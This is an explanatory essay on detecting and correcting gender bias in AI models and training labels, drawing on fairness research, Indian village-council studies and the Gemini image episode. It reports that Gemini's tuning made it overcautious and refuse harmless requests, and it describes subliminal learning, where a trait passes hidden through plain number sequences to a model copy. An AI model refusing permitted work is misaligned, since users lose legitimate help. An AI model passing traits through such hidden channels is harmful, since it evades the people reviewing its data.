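Selection can also produce a gap, even when every label is correct. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) prove that if the chance of entering the data depends on a person's sex and true label, any table is consistent with equal true rates in the full population. The 40% and 30% in the example would arise if effective women were about 64% as likely to enter the table as ineffective women, while men's chances didn't depend on how effective they were. That seems unlikely for elections, where barriers may well make the women who win better than average. But the developer would need knowledge about elections to reject this explanation, because the table can't rule it out.

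### Are stereotypes often accurate?

One objection to the argument is that many beliefs about groups are true, so a model that learns them has learned facts. For instance, in the word vectors that Caliskan and colleagues studied, how strongly an occupation was associated with women closely matched the actual share of women in that occupation.

This reply works when the belief can be checked against an independent measure. Labour statistics count the women in an occupation without relying on judgments of their ability, so they can show that most nurses are women. They can also show that a stereotype is false, as census data did for the belief that working women are younger than working men.

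Nobody has a similar count of effective legislators. The belief that 40% of men and 30% of women are effective matches the table exactly in both worlds, but in world B it is wrong about women. If the people who made the label shared that belief, checking it against the label is circular.

The objection is valid against anyone who treats every gap as an error. World A is possible, and there a developer who "corrects" the label makes the model less accurate. But even an accurate stereotype doesn't explain why the groups differ, and it adds little to a prediction about a candidate whose own record is long and detailed.

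### Is a large gap evidence of prejudice?

A large gap between women and men is evidence against chance as the explanation. If both groups were equally effective and the label were accurate, the shares labeled effective in samples of 1,000 each would rarely differ by more than about four percentage points, so a ten-point gap all but rules out chance.

The gap doesn't favour world B over world A. Evidence supports one explanation over another to the extent that it is more likely under the first, and both worlds would produce exactly this gap. Seeing the table should therefore not change the odds the developer gave the two worlds. A larger gap of 30 points would not by itself change this, because a version of either world could produce it too.

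People may still have good reasons for their starting odds. Suppose researchers had investigated many similar ratings and traced four out of five gaps of this size to the raters. The developer could then reasonably put the odds of world B at about four to one. A large gap would then suggest prejudice, but only because of the findings about other ratings. If those investigations had mostly found real differences, the same table would suggest a real difference here too.

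Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, make a similar point about American law. A difference in hiring rates is not enough to show that an employer discriminated, because the groups may differ in average performance. They argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove, since investigators can examine the training data, see which outcome the developer chose to predict and rerun the model with altered inputs. Such an investigation could show that the legislator model's gap comes from its label, but not whether the journalists who produced the label were right.

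### Can richer data narrow the possibilities?

The strongest reply is that real tables contain more than two percentages, and the extra detail can rule out some explanations for a pattern. Favier and colleagues illustrate this with an invented table of people who have different degrees.

| Share with a favourable label | Bachelor's | Master's | PhD | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 75% | 100% | 71% |
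| Women | 0% | 50% | 67% | 27% |

Suppose the label's errors depend only on a person's sex and on whether they deserve a favourable label, not on their degree, and that deserving people are more likely to get one than undeserving people. No man with only a bachelor's degree has a favourable label, so undeserving men never get one. Every man with a PhD has one, so deserving men always do. The men's rate of 71% must then be their true rate. Among women with PhDs, 67% have a favourable label, so at most a third of deserving women lack one. Women's true rate is then no more than 41%, so under these assumptions the true rates for men and women can't be equal.

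The data do not rule out prejudice. The same table could arise if women deserved a favourable label exactly as often as men with the same degree, but the label missed a third of the women who deserved one. In that case, 41% of women would deserve a favourable label. This is lower than the rate for men because fewer of the women have advanced degrees, but the label would still be treating women unfairly.

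The conclusion also assumes that the label's errors are unrelated to degrees. If the evaluators ignored every woman with only a bachelor's degree, equal true rates would be possible again. Favier and colleagues give a second table that is consistent with any shared true rate from 33% to 67%. They conclude that when a combination of assumptions fits the data, many different patterns of error fit too, and that choosing between them requires outside information.

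Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026) get a more precise answer from stronger assumptions in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*. They want to use data on the decisions people received to recover the decision each person deserved. They assume that sex makes no difference to what people with the same relevant features deserve, and that errors never favour the disadvantaged group or harm the advantaged one. They also need a feature that helps predict what people deserve but doesn't affect how often the decisions are wrong.

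Suppose experience in a state legislature is such a feature, and half of the women and half of the men have it. Either of two kinds of error could produce overall rates of 40% for men and 30% for women.

| Share marked as effective | Women without experience | Women with experience | Men without experience | Men with experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label misses one effective woman in four | 15% | 45% | 20% | 60% |
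| The label credits one ineffective man in seven | 15% | 45% | 27% | 53% |

Overlooking effective women at random lowers both of the women's rates by the same proportion, so the true rate with experience must be three times the true rate without it. Wrongly crediting ineffective men at random raises both of the men's rates, the lower one more. Only one pair of true rates fits all four numbers in each row (20% and 60% in the first, 15% and 45% in the second), so the developer can tell whether the label left out effective women or included ineffective men.

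World A, where every label is correct and women and men really differ, also fits both rows. The method rules out World A by assuming that women and men with the same features deserve the same result. Zhang and colleagues provide ways to check how much their answers change when their assumptions fail, which helps a developer who finds those assumptions plausible but not certain.

Researchers can also calculate a range instead of an exact value. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, calculate limits on measures of counterfactual fairness, which concern what would have happened if a person's race or sex had been different. They apply the method to data on COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. A narrow range could be enough for a decision.

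A second outcome can be more informative than another feature. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a college that relies on teachers' recommendation letters. If students from one group consistently get better grades at college than their letters suggest, an algorithm given each student's group can detect this and adjust for it. The adjustment is sound if professors grade more fairly than teachers write letters. But the same pattern would appear if professors favoured that group, and the adjustment would then add to the unfairness.

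Other recent methods look for wrong labels in the training data. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, study models trained on human-drawn outlines to outline objects in pictures, such as skin lesions. They flag places where a model confidently disagrees with the human outline and compare how often this happens in different groups. They caution that without independently verified outlines, the flags are only estimates and may reflect the model's own systematic errors. They also try to identify the group with better labels automatically by choosing the one the model learns more easily, but note that this group's pictures may simply be easier.

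*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) traces a model's wrong predictions on test cases back to the training examples that most influenced them. This requires someone to know which predictions were wrong. If the same journalists supplied both the training and test labels, a model that overlooks the same women as the journalists will appear to have made no mistake.

Both methods work best when the errors are scattered. If the journalists missed effective women at random, the data would include many similar women with favourable labels, and a model could flag the exceptions. But if they consistently ignored women who worked on child care, the model would learn to classify such women as ineffective, and its confident predictions would match the label for every one of them.

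## What evidence from outside the data can settle it?

A developer who wants to know whether journalists overlooked effective women needs evidence that doesn't depend on the journalists' ratings. In the example above, the label marked 700 of the 1,000 women as ineffective. Suppose the developer picks 30 of those 700 at random and pays retired committee staff to judge their work from bill files with the names removed. In world A, where the label is right, none of the 30 was effective. In world B, 100 of the 700 were effective, so a random 30 would include at least one effective woman about 99% of the time.

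Thirty reviews can therefore settle a question that a million more rows of data could not, if the reviewers make no mistakes. If they sometimes mistake an ineffective member for an effective one, the developer needs more reviews, and must also have a matching sample of men reviewed to see how often that happens.

### Benchmarks

The reviewers' verdicts would serve as ground truth, a trusted outside measure for checking data or a model. Ground truth is easy to get for anything officials already count, such as the ages of working women and men.

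The right benchmark depends on what the user wanted. Suppose a language model writes stories about members of Congress, and 20% of the members in them are women. That share is too low for today's Congress, where women hold about 28% of the seats, and far too high for all of Congress's history, since women are 3.5% of everyone who has ever served. It is also less than half of women's share of the adult population. All three benchmarks are accurate, but the first fits a request for a story set now, the second a story set at a random point in history, and the third a picture of the country.

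None of these counts can show whether the world they describe is just. A model that made exactly 28% of its members women would match the share in the current Congress, but it would also reproduce the effect of any discrimination that still keeps women out.

### Changing only the sex

A counterfactual test changes one attribute of an input, such as sex, and checks whether the output changes. The hiring experiments that swapped the names on a résumé did this. Because the researchers changed only the name, differences in education or experience can't explain a gap in results between the two versions. If the gap is larger than the variation between repeated runs, the model is responding to something in the change.

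Pretraining text, post-training and the wording of the prompt could each produce the response, and the test doesn't show which did. Running the same test on a model before and after post-training narrows down the source, but only developers who have both versions can do this.

Names are a common source of error because they suggest age, ethnicity and class as well as gender. If the woman is called Ethel and the man Tyler, the model's output may differ because the names suggest a sixty-year age gap. Researchers can use many pairs of names matched on these traits, or change only "Mr" to "Ms".

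Implied traits are harder to deal with, because a person's sex changes what the rest of the record implies. Suppose a woman and a man both won House seats in 1975 after identical careers. If voters demanded more of women, as Anzia and Berry argue, she was probably the stronger candidate, and a model that scores her higher may be making a sound inference. Changing the sex can also make other details odd. A man who lists a women's college alumni group is an unusual applicant, and a model might score him lower for being unusual.

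A model can also pass the test and still disadvantage women through proxies. In the invented House where nearly all the committee chairs were men, the model without a column for sex passes because changing a member's sex cannot alter its prediction. The model with the column fails, although its average gap between women and men was much smaller. A fuller test would estimate what career the same person would have had as a woman, which can't be done by editing one word of an input.

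Unrealistic prompts can also hide a response, as Karvonen and Marks found in hiring. A party should therefore run the test on the prompts it will use, with biographies of normal length.

### Villages that had to elect a woman

A 1993 amendment to India's constitution comes much closer to changing the sex of an officeholder than editing a prompt does. It required states to reserve a third of village council leadership posts for women. Each council covers about 10,000 people in several villages and looks after local works such as wells and roads. Its head, the pradhan, is the only full-time member.

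In the state of West Bengal, officials listed the councils by an existing serial number and reserved every third one, starting with the first. They kept separate lists for councils whose leadership they had set aside for disadvantaged castes and tribes. Chattopadhyay and Duflo (2004), in *Women as Policy Makers*, rebuilt the lists for one district, Birbhum, and confirmed that officials had followed the rule exactly. A council's serial number should have nothing to do with what its voters think of women, so the rule should work much like a lottery even though the selection wasn't random. Census figures from before the reform showed no significant differences between the reserved councils and the rest.

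Records of ordinary elections can't show what difference a woman leader makes, because voters decide where women serve. Suppose that villages willing to elect a woman also care more about water and would repair 20 wells under any leader, while other villages would repair 14. The records would then show women repairing six more wells than men, even though the leader's sex made no difference. When officials use serial numbers to choose which villages to reserve for women leaders, both kinds of village appear in the reserved and unreserved groups in about the same proportions. A difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance must come from the reservation.

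Reservation also provides evidence that ordinary elections don't. Women headed all of the reserved councils in Birbhum but only 6.5% of the others. Without reservation, men would therefore have headed most of the reserved councils, and there would be no record of how women performed there.

Chattopadhyay and Duflo surveyed 161 councils in Birbhum in 2000. In 2002, they surveyed 100 hamlets in Udaipur, a poorer and drier district of Rajasthan. Groups of villagers drew maps of their local facilities and said which ones the council had built or repaired in the previous two years or so.

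| Outcome | Councils reserved for women | Other councils |
|---|---|---|
| West Bengal: drinking water facilities built or repaired, per village | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| West Bengal: villages with roads in good condition | 41% | 23% |
| West Bengal: councils with an informal school | 67% | 82% |
| Rajasthan: drinking water facilities built or repaired, per hamlet | 7.3 | 4.7 |
| Rajasthan: hamlets with roads in good condition | 90% | 98% |

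Roads improved under women leaders in West Bengal and got worse under them in Rajasthan, which fits what women in each state had asked for. In West Bengal, roads made up 31% of women's requests for public works and 25% of men's. In Rajasthan, they made up 13% of women's requests and 23% of men's. Chattopadhyay and Duflo point out that women supplied most of the labour for road building in West Bengal, while in Rajasthan men travelled long distances to find work. In both states, women asked for drinking water more often than men did. Irrigation did not fit the pattern, because men in West Bengal asked for it far more often than women, yet reserved councils did not clearly build less of it.

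The women in West Bengal had 7.1 years of schooling on average, against 9.9 for the heads of unreserved councils, and were more likely to be poor. None had led a council before. To separate the effect of sex from that of inexperience, the researchers compared the reserved councils with others whose heads were also new, because the reservation rules had barred their male predecessors from standing again. The reserved councils still had 8.4 more water facilities per village, close to the original difference of 9.1, though the smaller sample made this estimate too imprecise to rule out chance. The difference in roads remained clear.

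The experiment shows what happened when a council had to have a woman as its leader. It compares women who won contests open only to women with the winners of open contests, not the average woman with the average man. It also doesn't show which leaders were better. More wells and fewer informal schools reflect different priorities, and whether they are an improvement depends on what a village needs.

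### How villagers judged the women

For *Powerful Women* (2009), Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned to Birbhum after a second round of reservations and asked 13,210 adults in 495 villages how well their council heads were doing. These answers resemble the journalists' ratings in the legislator example, except that the researchers also had a separate measure of the council heads' work.

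Men's ratings of women leaders did not match the state of village facilities. Where the head of a council was reserved for a woman for the first time, men rated her 0.2 standard deviations lower than men elsewhere rated the heads of councils that had never had a reservation. Yet her villages had 0.19 standard deviations more new and repaired facilities, of about the same quality, and people there were less likely to have paid a bribe for a ration card or a water connection. A model trained on the men's ratings would therefore score these women below the other heads, although the same model trained on facility counts would score them above.

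Men may have had good reasons for their ratings, such as wanting different facilities or noticing failures that the survey missed. The researchers therefore ran a counterfactual test on the villagers. Everyone heard the same speech, in which a council leader responds to a complaint about a broken well by asking villagers to contribute money and work. Half heard a recording in a woman's voice and half in a man's. They also heard a short story about a leader choosing between a drinking water project and an irrigation project, again with only the leader's sex changed.

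In villages that had never had a reserved head, men rated the woman 0.054 standard deviations lower than the man for the same words and decisions. In villages with a current or past reservation, they rated her 0.038 higher, barely distinguishable from no difference. Because officials had in effect assigned the reservations at random, the reservations must have caused the change in bias, something the speech alone could not have shown.

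This evidence comes closest to distinguishing world A from world B, and it supports a mixed answer. Identical speeches received different ratings, so the ratings did contain some prejudice. But that gap is only about a quarter of the gap in the ratings of real leaders, so other causes probably contributed, though the comparison is rough because the two scales differ slightly. For example, the researchers could not rule out that the first women leaders were worse at getting credit for their work.

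Women's ratings showed a smaller bias that was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and reservation did not clearly change it. Beaman and colleagues suggest that many of these women had little contact with village politics, since they were less likely than men to know the head's name.

Men's beliefs changed more than their preferences. The researchers used the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words and pictures into paired categories. Someone who sorts faster when men are paired with leadership and women with domestic activities is said to associate those ideas more strongly. Men's association of leadership with men was much weaker in villages with a reservation. But men in villages without one rated male leaders in general 1.4 points higher than female leaders on a ten-point scale, and reservation did not reduce that preference, which if anything grew by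 0.2 points. Critics of the timed test question whether it measures a person's own attitudes or just familiarity with the culture's, and in Birbhum more than a third of the results were unusable because people were too slow or made too many mistakes.

Voters' behaviour changed slowly. In the 2008 election, women became heads of 18.5% of the unreserved councils that had already had two reserved terms, compared with 11% of those that had had none. A single reserved term made no clear difference.

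### Larger studies find less

Later research with far more councils has mostly found smaller effects. *The Limits of Electoral Gender Quotas in Rural Local Bodies* (Karekurve-Ramachandra and Sood, 2026) followed more than 25,000 councils in Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh through four elections. In Rajasthan, an earlier reservation did not help women win the post once it was open to everyone, and may have hurt their chances. In Uttar Pradesh, it raised their chances by 1 to 4 percentage points, from a base of between 15% and 19%, and repeated reservations did not add to the gain. The West Bengal estimate, a rise of 7.6 points after two reserved terms, has a margin of error of about 8 points, so it is compatible with a gain as small as the one in Uttar Pradesh.

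The same researchers had callers phone about 1,000 council heads in Rajasthan. The calls reached the elected person 76% of the time in open seats and 9% of the time in seats reserved for women, where male relatives answered 85% of calls. In the city of Jaipur, 31.7% of calls to women in reserved seats reached them.

If a husband runs the council, reservation changes who holds the office more than who makes the decisions. An outcome recorded under a woman's name would then be weak evidence of how women govern, and villagers would have no chance to revise their opinion of women leaders. Answering the phone is an imperfect sign of who holds power, and how often husbands govern in their wives' place probably varies by region. Ban and Rao, in *Tokenism or Agency*, used the same kind of natural experiment in South India and found no evidence that women leaders there were tokens.

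The effects on public works are also in dispute. *New Evidence on the Effects of Randomly Assigned Reservations for Women Leaders*, a preliminary paper by Green, Singh and Sood, examines 4,351 councils in Rajasthan, using government records of a national programme that employs villagers on local projects. Councils without a reservation in 2005 or 2010 averaged 51.6 projects between 2011 and 2014, including 5.8 for water conservation and 7.9 for roads. A reservation in 2010 led to an estimated 0.9 fewer projects overall, with a margin of error of about 3.5. The estimates for water conservation and roads were 0.05 and 0.4 more projects. Four reserved terms in a row made no detectable difference either.

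The 2004 study found 56% more drinking water facilities in Rajasthan's reserved councils, in a sample of 100 hamlets. A water conservation project under a jobs programme is different from a repaired hand pump, and the later study covers a different decade, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But Green and colleagues had enough data to detect effects much smaller than the original one and did not find them, so the early results are a weak basis for general claims about what women leaders do. *Does female reservation affect long-term political outcomes?* found, using nationwide data over 15 years, that leaders' qualifications fell and services often got worse, though women took more part in politics and villagers became better able to hold leaders to account.

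Random assignment gives sound evidence about particular places and years, and results differ even within India. Seats in the US Congress aren't assigned at random, so a party can't use results from Birbhum, a district in West Bengal, to estimate the size of its own model's error. It can still learn from Birbhum that people may rate women leaders lower than their achievements warrant, and that those achievements are worth measuring separately.

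### From an output back to the training data

Evidence about people can show that a label is wrong, but researchers have to study a language model and its training data to find out why it produces a skewed answer.

If the developer has published the training corpus, the simplest method is to search it, as Seshadri and colleagues did with the captions used to train Stable Diffusion. A search shows that a pattern is present, but not that the model learned its answer from it. For example, the speech translation systems that Conti and colleagues studied often chose the rarer of two word forms.

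Tracing starts from the model's output instead. Liu, Blanton and colleagues described one tool for this, OLMoTrace, in 2025. It takes a response from one of the open OLMo language models and searches trillions of word fragments within seconds to find passages in the training data that match parts of the response word for word. This works well for a distinctive phrase or a made-up fact about a senator, but it helps much less with the word "he" after "the senator said", because that wording may appear in thousands of documents and no single one is the source.

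Influence functions address that problem by estimating how the model's output would change if a given training example counted for slightly more or less. They can attribute a small part of the output to each of many documents that share no wording with it. For large models, though, the calculation relies on approximations. An influential document also need not be prejudiced, since an accurate list of nineteenth-century senators could push a model towards "he" as strongly as an insult would.

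Retraining a model on altered data is the most direct test. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) did this with Pythia, a family of open models whose training data and order of training are public. They repeated the last part of the training from saved copies of the models, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The retrained models showed less gender stereotyping on standard tests. Since nothing else had changed, the pronouns must have caused the difference.

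The result doesn't show that the original pronouns reflected prejudice, as most of them may have referred correctly to real men. Few people can afford to retrain a leading model even once, so researchers use small ones, and the result may not carry over. The legislator model, by contrast, takes seconds to refit on a table with a few thousand rows, so its developer could drop a decade of data, replace the journalists' ratings with counts of laws, and see which change closes the gap.

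### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal numbers. A classifier can sometimes read gender from them, as in the small Dutch model that Klein and colleagues trained, but the model may not use that information to produce its answers. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the numbers and see whether the output changes, as Karvonen and Marks did by shifting the directions that represented race and sex.

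In many languages, a direction that separates masculine words from feminine ones will also mix grammar with ideas about women and men. Spanish, for example, makes the moon feminine and the sun masculine, and every article and adjective has to agree, so a model needs to track gender even when writing about objects. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, tried to isolate the grammar by placing about 6,000 nouns for inanimate things in each of Spanish and French in short, neutral sentences with few other hints of gender. This gave a purer grammatical direction than sentences from Wikipedia did. Subtracting the average embedding of feminine nouns from that of masculine nouns worked better than more elaborate methods.

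Dutch presents a related complication because many of its job titles were historically masculine and are now increasingly used for everyone. Klein and colleagues warn that the model's behaviour can't be interpreted without taking this into account. When the model represents such a title as male, it may have learned an old rule of usage as well as an association between the job and men.

### Models that pass direct questions

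Asking a chatbot whether women make good legislators is a poor test of bias, because post-training teaches models to give acceptable answers to such questions. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, adapted the Implicit Association Test for models. They could not use reaction times, so they asked a model to match each word in a list with one of two names or groups. For instance, a model might assign words about careers and words about the home to a woman's name or a man's. They also asked models to choose between two people for different roles, since a slight preference is easier to see in a choice than in separate ratings.

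The researchers tested eight models that developers had trained to avoid expressing prejudice. The models did well on direct questions about bias, but their associations across 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health broadly followed those common in society.

This result should be read with caution, because a model that must assign every word to one name or the other can't answer that there is no connection. It may also be answering, correctly, a question about how people usually write. And associations don't reliably predict the direction of decisions, since in most of the recent résumé tests the models favoured women. A party should give more weight to a model's choices between realistic candidates than to its word associations, and very little to its statements about its own fairness.

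### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Searching a corpus for the source of a skew works only if the source looks relevant to a reader. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that it may not when one model learns from another's output. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except plain lists of numbers, so the data contained no words, and trained a second copy of the original model on it. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

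The transfer generally failed when the two models came from different families, which suggests that the numbers contained no hidden message about owls that any reader could decode. The likely explanation is that two copies of a model start with the same weights. The instruction slightly changes how one copy behaves, and training the other to imitate its output, on any subject, tends to shift the other's behaviour in the same direction. The researchers proved a version of this for a single small step of training.

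Cloud and colleagues studied preferences for animals and trees, and some harmful behaviour, so we can only infer that gender bias could spread in the same way. If it can, a developer could remove every mention of women and politics from a synthetic corpus and still pass on the bias of the model that wrote it, and searching the text would not reveal it. To test for this, the developer could have a model from a different family write a similar corpus, train a fresh copy of the developer's own model on each corpus, and compare how the two copies judge the same candidates.

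## Which skews should be corrected, and which corrections work?

After finding the source of a skew, a developer still has to decide whether to remove it. A model is right to say that most members of Congress are men, but if it rates a woman as a less effective legislator for that reason, it is judging her by a fact about the group. People draw the line between these cases in different places because they disagree about what a model's output should match.

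### What a model should match

For many questions, the answer should match present facts, even unwelcome ones. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring differences between groups. But some differences are real and relevant. American conscription law, for example, applies to men but not women. Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions, half of which a model can answer correctly only by distinguishing between groups. Two models with nearly perfect scores on popular older tests rarely scored above 75% on the new ones.

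Telling a model to be unbiased is a common and easy correction, but it usually lowered scores on those questions. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither sex was. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions more sensibly.

A rival goal is to treat individuals alike whatever their group. *Fact-or-Fair* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) accepts group statistics as answers to questions about groups but not as grounds for judging a person. Huang and colleagues asked models which sex or race has the highest rate on each of 19 measures, such as unemployment and voter turnout. They also asked models to choose between invented people, for example by guessing which of four pupils would do best at school. The prompt gave only each person's name, age, sex and race, so the researchers wanted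 the choices to be spread evenly.

They also proved that accuracy limits evenness. If a model chooses between two options and matches the statistics a share *a* of the time, its evenness score, which runs from 0 to 1, can be at most

−a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

At 90% accuracy the limit is 0.47, and at 100% it is zero. But the limit applies only to answers to the same set of questions, so a model that can distinguish questions about groups from questions about individuals can be accurate on the first and even-handed on the second.

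In *A More Equal Future?*, Simons and Frankel (2022) defend a more demanding goal, resisting patterns that past exclusion produced. They contrast two ideas behind American discrimination law. Anti-classification forbids decisions based on traits such as sex. Anti-subordination is the goal of ending one social group's power over another. Both rule out a job advertisement that bans women, but they conflict when a developer can narrow a gap between women and men only by giving the model each person's sex.

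Simons and Frankel side with anti-subordination where a gap threatens political equality, meaning every citizen's ability to take part in public life as an equal. Being refused a wedding cake is unjust, but it doesn't obviously threaten that ability, whereas losing access to good jobs or housing can. They would place stricter duties on institutions that control more important things. A party's choice of candidates should rank high in importance, since it helps decide who can hold power.

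One objection is that a man may lose a place because of exclusion he had no part in. Simons and Frankel accept unequal treatment only to help the disadvantaged group, and they want citizens to keep arguing about which inequalities matter. Their view of democracy is reasonable, but it doesn't specify how large an adjustment a developer should make.

### Two requests that sound alike

A party might ask a model "who is likely to win this seat?" or "who would do the job well?"

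Predicting who will win means predicting what voters, donors and party workers will do, including anything they do out of prejudice. If voters in a district would take three points off any woman's share of the vote, an accurate forecast includes those three points. A model that ignored her sex would overrate her chances, and she might give up her job to run because of its forecast. Political equality matters for what the party does with the forecast, such as refusing to back her, but doesn't require the forecast to be false. In the United States the adjustment might be small, because women who run win about as often as men.

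A prediction of who will do the job well should not reflect voters' prejudice. Someone who wants the model to match the facts has no agreed measure of them, only labels such as the Legislative Effectiveness Score. Treating individuals alike means giving a man and a woman who are both newcomers the same score if they have the same record, even if the woman had to be more able to build hers. Someone concerned with political equality would also question the record itself. If party leaders kept women from chairing committees, a model that scores past chairs higher continues that exclusion, and the developer may need to use sex in the model to offset it.

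A language model could easily mix up the two requests, because articles about promising candidates tend to discuss their chances of winning and abilities together. A party that wants to know about ability should leave polls and fundraising totals out of the prompt.

### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

Simons and Frankel imagine a social network that shows people the job advertisements they are most likely to click. Women on the network click more often on short-term and lower-paid jobs, so the software shows them more of those. The software then learns from the clicks women make within that narrower selection.

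An election forecast can work the same way. Suppose any newcomer, woman or man, wins a certain kind of seat 55% of the time with the party's full support and 35% of the time without it. The party fully supports anyone whose forecast is at least 45%. A model trained on old records gives men a 50% chance and women 40%. The party therefore fully supports only the men, who win 55% of their races, while the women win 35%. When the developer retrains the model on these results, the gap in its forecasts grows from 10 points to 20.

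From then on the forecasts are accurate, so checking them against results would reveal nothing wrong. Yet if the original model had given women 50% and men 40%, the same process would have produced equally accurate forecasts that favoured women. The party could detect the problem by fully supporting a few low-scoring candidates chosen by lottery and seeing how often they win.

The damage depends on how sharply the party reacts to the forecasts. Suppose that instead of using a cut-off, it spends a little more on candidates with better forecasts, so that a candidate's chance of winning is 20% plus 0.6 times the forecast. Men with a forecast of 50% then win 50% of the time, and women with a forecast of 40% win 44% of the time. Retraining the model on these results raises the women's forecast to 44%, so they win 46.4% of the time, and the gap keeps shrinking with each retraining.

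Forecasts of ability can also cause the outcomes they predict. If leaders give the best committee posts to newcomers whom the model rates highly, those newcomers will probably pass more laws.

### Changing the records

The simplest correction is to drop old records. The Australian Human Rights Commission (2020) tested this on simulated data about an electricity company that selects customers it expects to be profitable. Women appeared less profitable than men in the old records, but that difference has gone by the time the company uses the model.

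| Training data | All women compared with all men | Suitable women compared with suitable men |
|---|---|---|
| Old records | Selected 16% less often | Selected 13% less often |
| Old records without the column for sex | Selected 10% less often | Selected 8% less often |
| Current records | Selected 1% less often | Selected equally often |

Deleting the column only partly helped, because the model started scoring people lower if they visited websites popular with women. The company also lost money by relying on the old records, because it turned away women who would have been good customers.

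The simulation had enough current records to learn from, but the Commission warns that developers often have too few, as does the fictional company with 40 customers in its other example. Instead of discarding old records, a developer can model how the pattern has changed over time and adjust the predictions.

For the legislator model, dropping old records loses less information than the number of records suggests. The precision of an estimated gap between women and men depends roughly on n × p × (1 − p), where n is the number of members and p is the share who are women. This comes to about 24 for the Congress of 1985–86 and about 109 for the Congress of November 2026. If scores vary equally widely in both, the recent Congress provides more than four times as much information about the gap. The estimated weight on chairing a committee would lose more precision, because the House has only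 about twenty chairs at a time. Dropping old records also won't correct the ratings if journalists still underrate women, because recent ratings will contain the same error.

Developers can also keep all the records and change how much each one counts. In the invented corpus where "he" follows "the senator said that" 80% of the time, counting every "she" four times makes the two pronouns equally common, and training then moves the model to an even split. Reweighting can't balance the records of Congresses before 1917, because they had no women. The Congress of 1985–86 had 25, so each would have to count about 20 times to balance the men. Any oddity in one woman's career would then count about 20 times too.

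Balancing the number of men and women in the data also doesn't change how they were labeled. If journalists marked 40% of the men and 30% of the women as effective, counting each woman 20 times would still leave the women's rate at 30%.

Another method adds a copy of each sentence with the sex swapped, so that "he chairs the committee" also appears as "she chairs the committee". In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) further trained several older language models on text balanced this way. They measured bias from the probabilities the models gave to "he" and "she" in sentences about professions. For BERT-base, a small Google model, the bias score fell from 1.27 to 0.08, while performance on other tasks held up. The result is strong but narrow, because the test measures almost exactly what the extra training changed.

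Swapping gendered words also makes some true historical statements false. A sentence about the first woman in Congress becomes a false claim about the first man, and a developer who swaps everything teaches the model that half the senators of 1850 were women.

Swapping sex in a table gives a linear regression the same weights as deleting the sex column. If the developer copies every legislator's row, changing only the sex and keeping the score, women and men in the new table have identical careers and scores, so the regression gives sex a weight of zero. The model can still penalise women through proxies such as committee chairs.

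### Removing a gender direction from word vectors

In word vectors, the difference between the lists of numbers for "he" and "she" gives a direction, and a word's position along it shows which pronoun the word is closer to. An influential method from 2016, by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, removes that position from every word that isn't gendered by definition. If w is a word's vector and g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, the new vector is

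w′ = w − (w · g)g

"Nurse" is then no closer to "she" than to "he", while "mother" keeps its gender.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much gender bias remains after the correction. They took the 5,000 words that had leaned most strongly male or female beforehand, trained a classifier on the corrected vectors of 1,000 of them, and had it guess which way the other 4,000 had originally leaned. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 98% for uncorrected vectors. Another method tries during training to confine gender to a single number in each vector, which developers can later drop. It removed less of the bias, and the classifier was right 97% of the time.

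This happens because the correction moves words relative to "he" and "she" but hardly changes their distances from each other. "Nurse" stays near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", so a classifier trained on the original gender associations of a few of these words can predict the rest. Gonen and Goldberg warn that if a CV-screening program learned from biased decisions to mark down one word associated with women, it would tend to mark down that word's neighbours too.

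The test used the most strongly gendered words, so the classifier would probably do worse on ordinary vocabulary. Some of what it recovered was also similarity in meaning rather than bias. Nurses and caregivers do similar work, and separating the two words to hide their gender associations would make the model represent both less accurately. But the experiment shows that a zero score on the gender direction is poor evidence that a model has no gender bias.

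### Post-training and the Gemini pictures

In February 2024, Google launched a feature that let its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people. Users soon found it drawing Black Vikings and Asian Nazis, and Google paused the feature about three weeks after launch. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a user who asked for football players wouldn't see only one ethnicity. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range is plainly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

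Google had applied the same correction to image requests like "a football player" and "a German soldier in 1943". Variety does no harm in the first case because no single picture of a football player is the correct one, but historians know the make-up of the German soldiers of 1943.

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the same kind of error in other image generators. They collected 756 examples of groups who took part in historical events and checked whether the pictures showed the right sexes or races. Without special instructions, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 was 78% accurate about which sexes were present. Adding an instruction that people of any gender could take the role reduced this to 70%. When the researchers had a language model look up the event on Wikipedia and add the facts to the prompt, accuracy rose to 79%.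 For race, the figures were 65%, 56% and 69%. Looking up the facts therefore made up for the accuracy lost to the instruction, although even the best results contained many errors.

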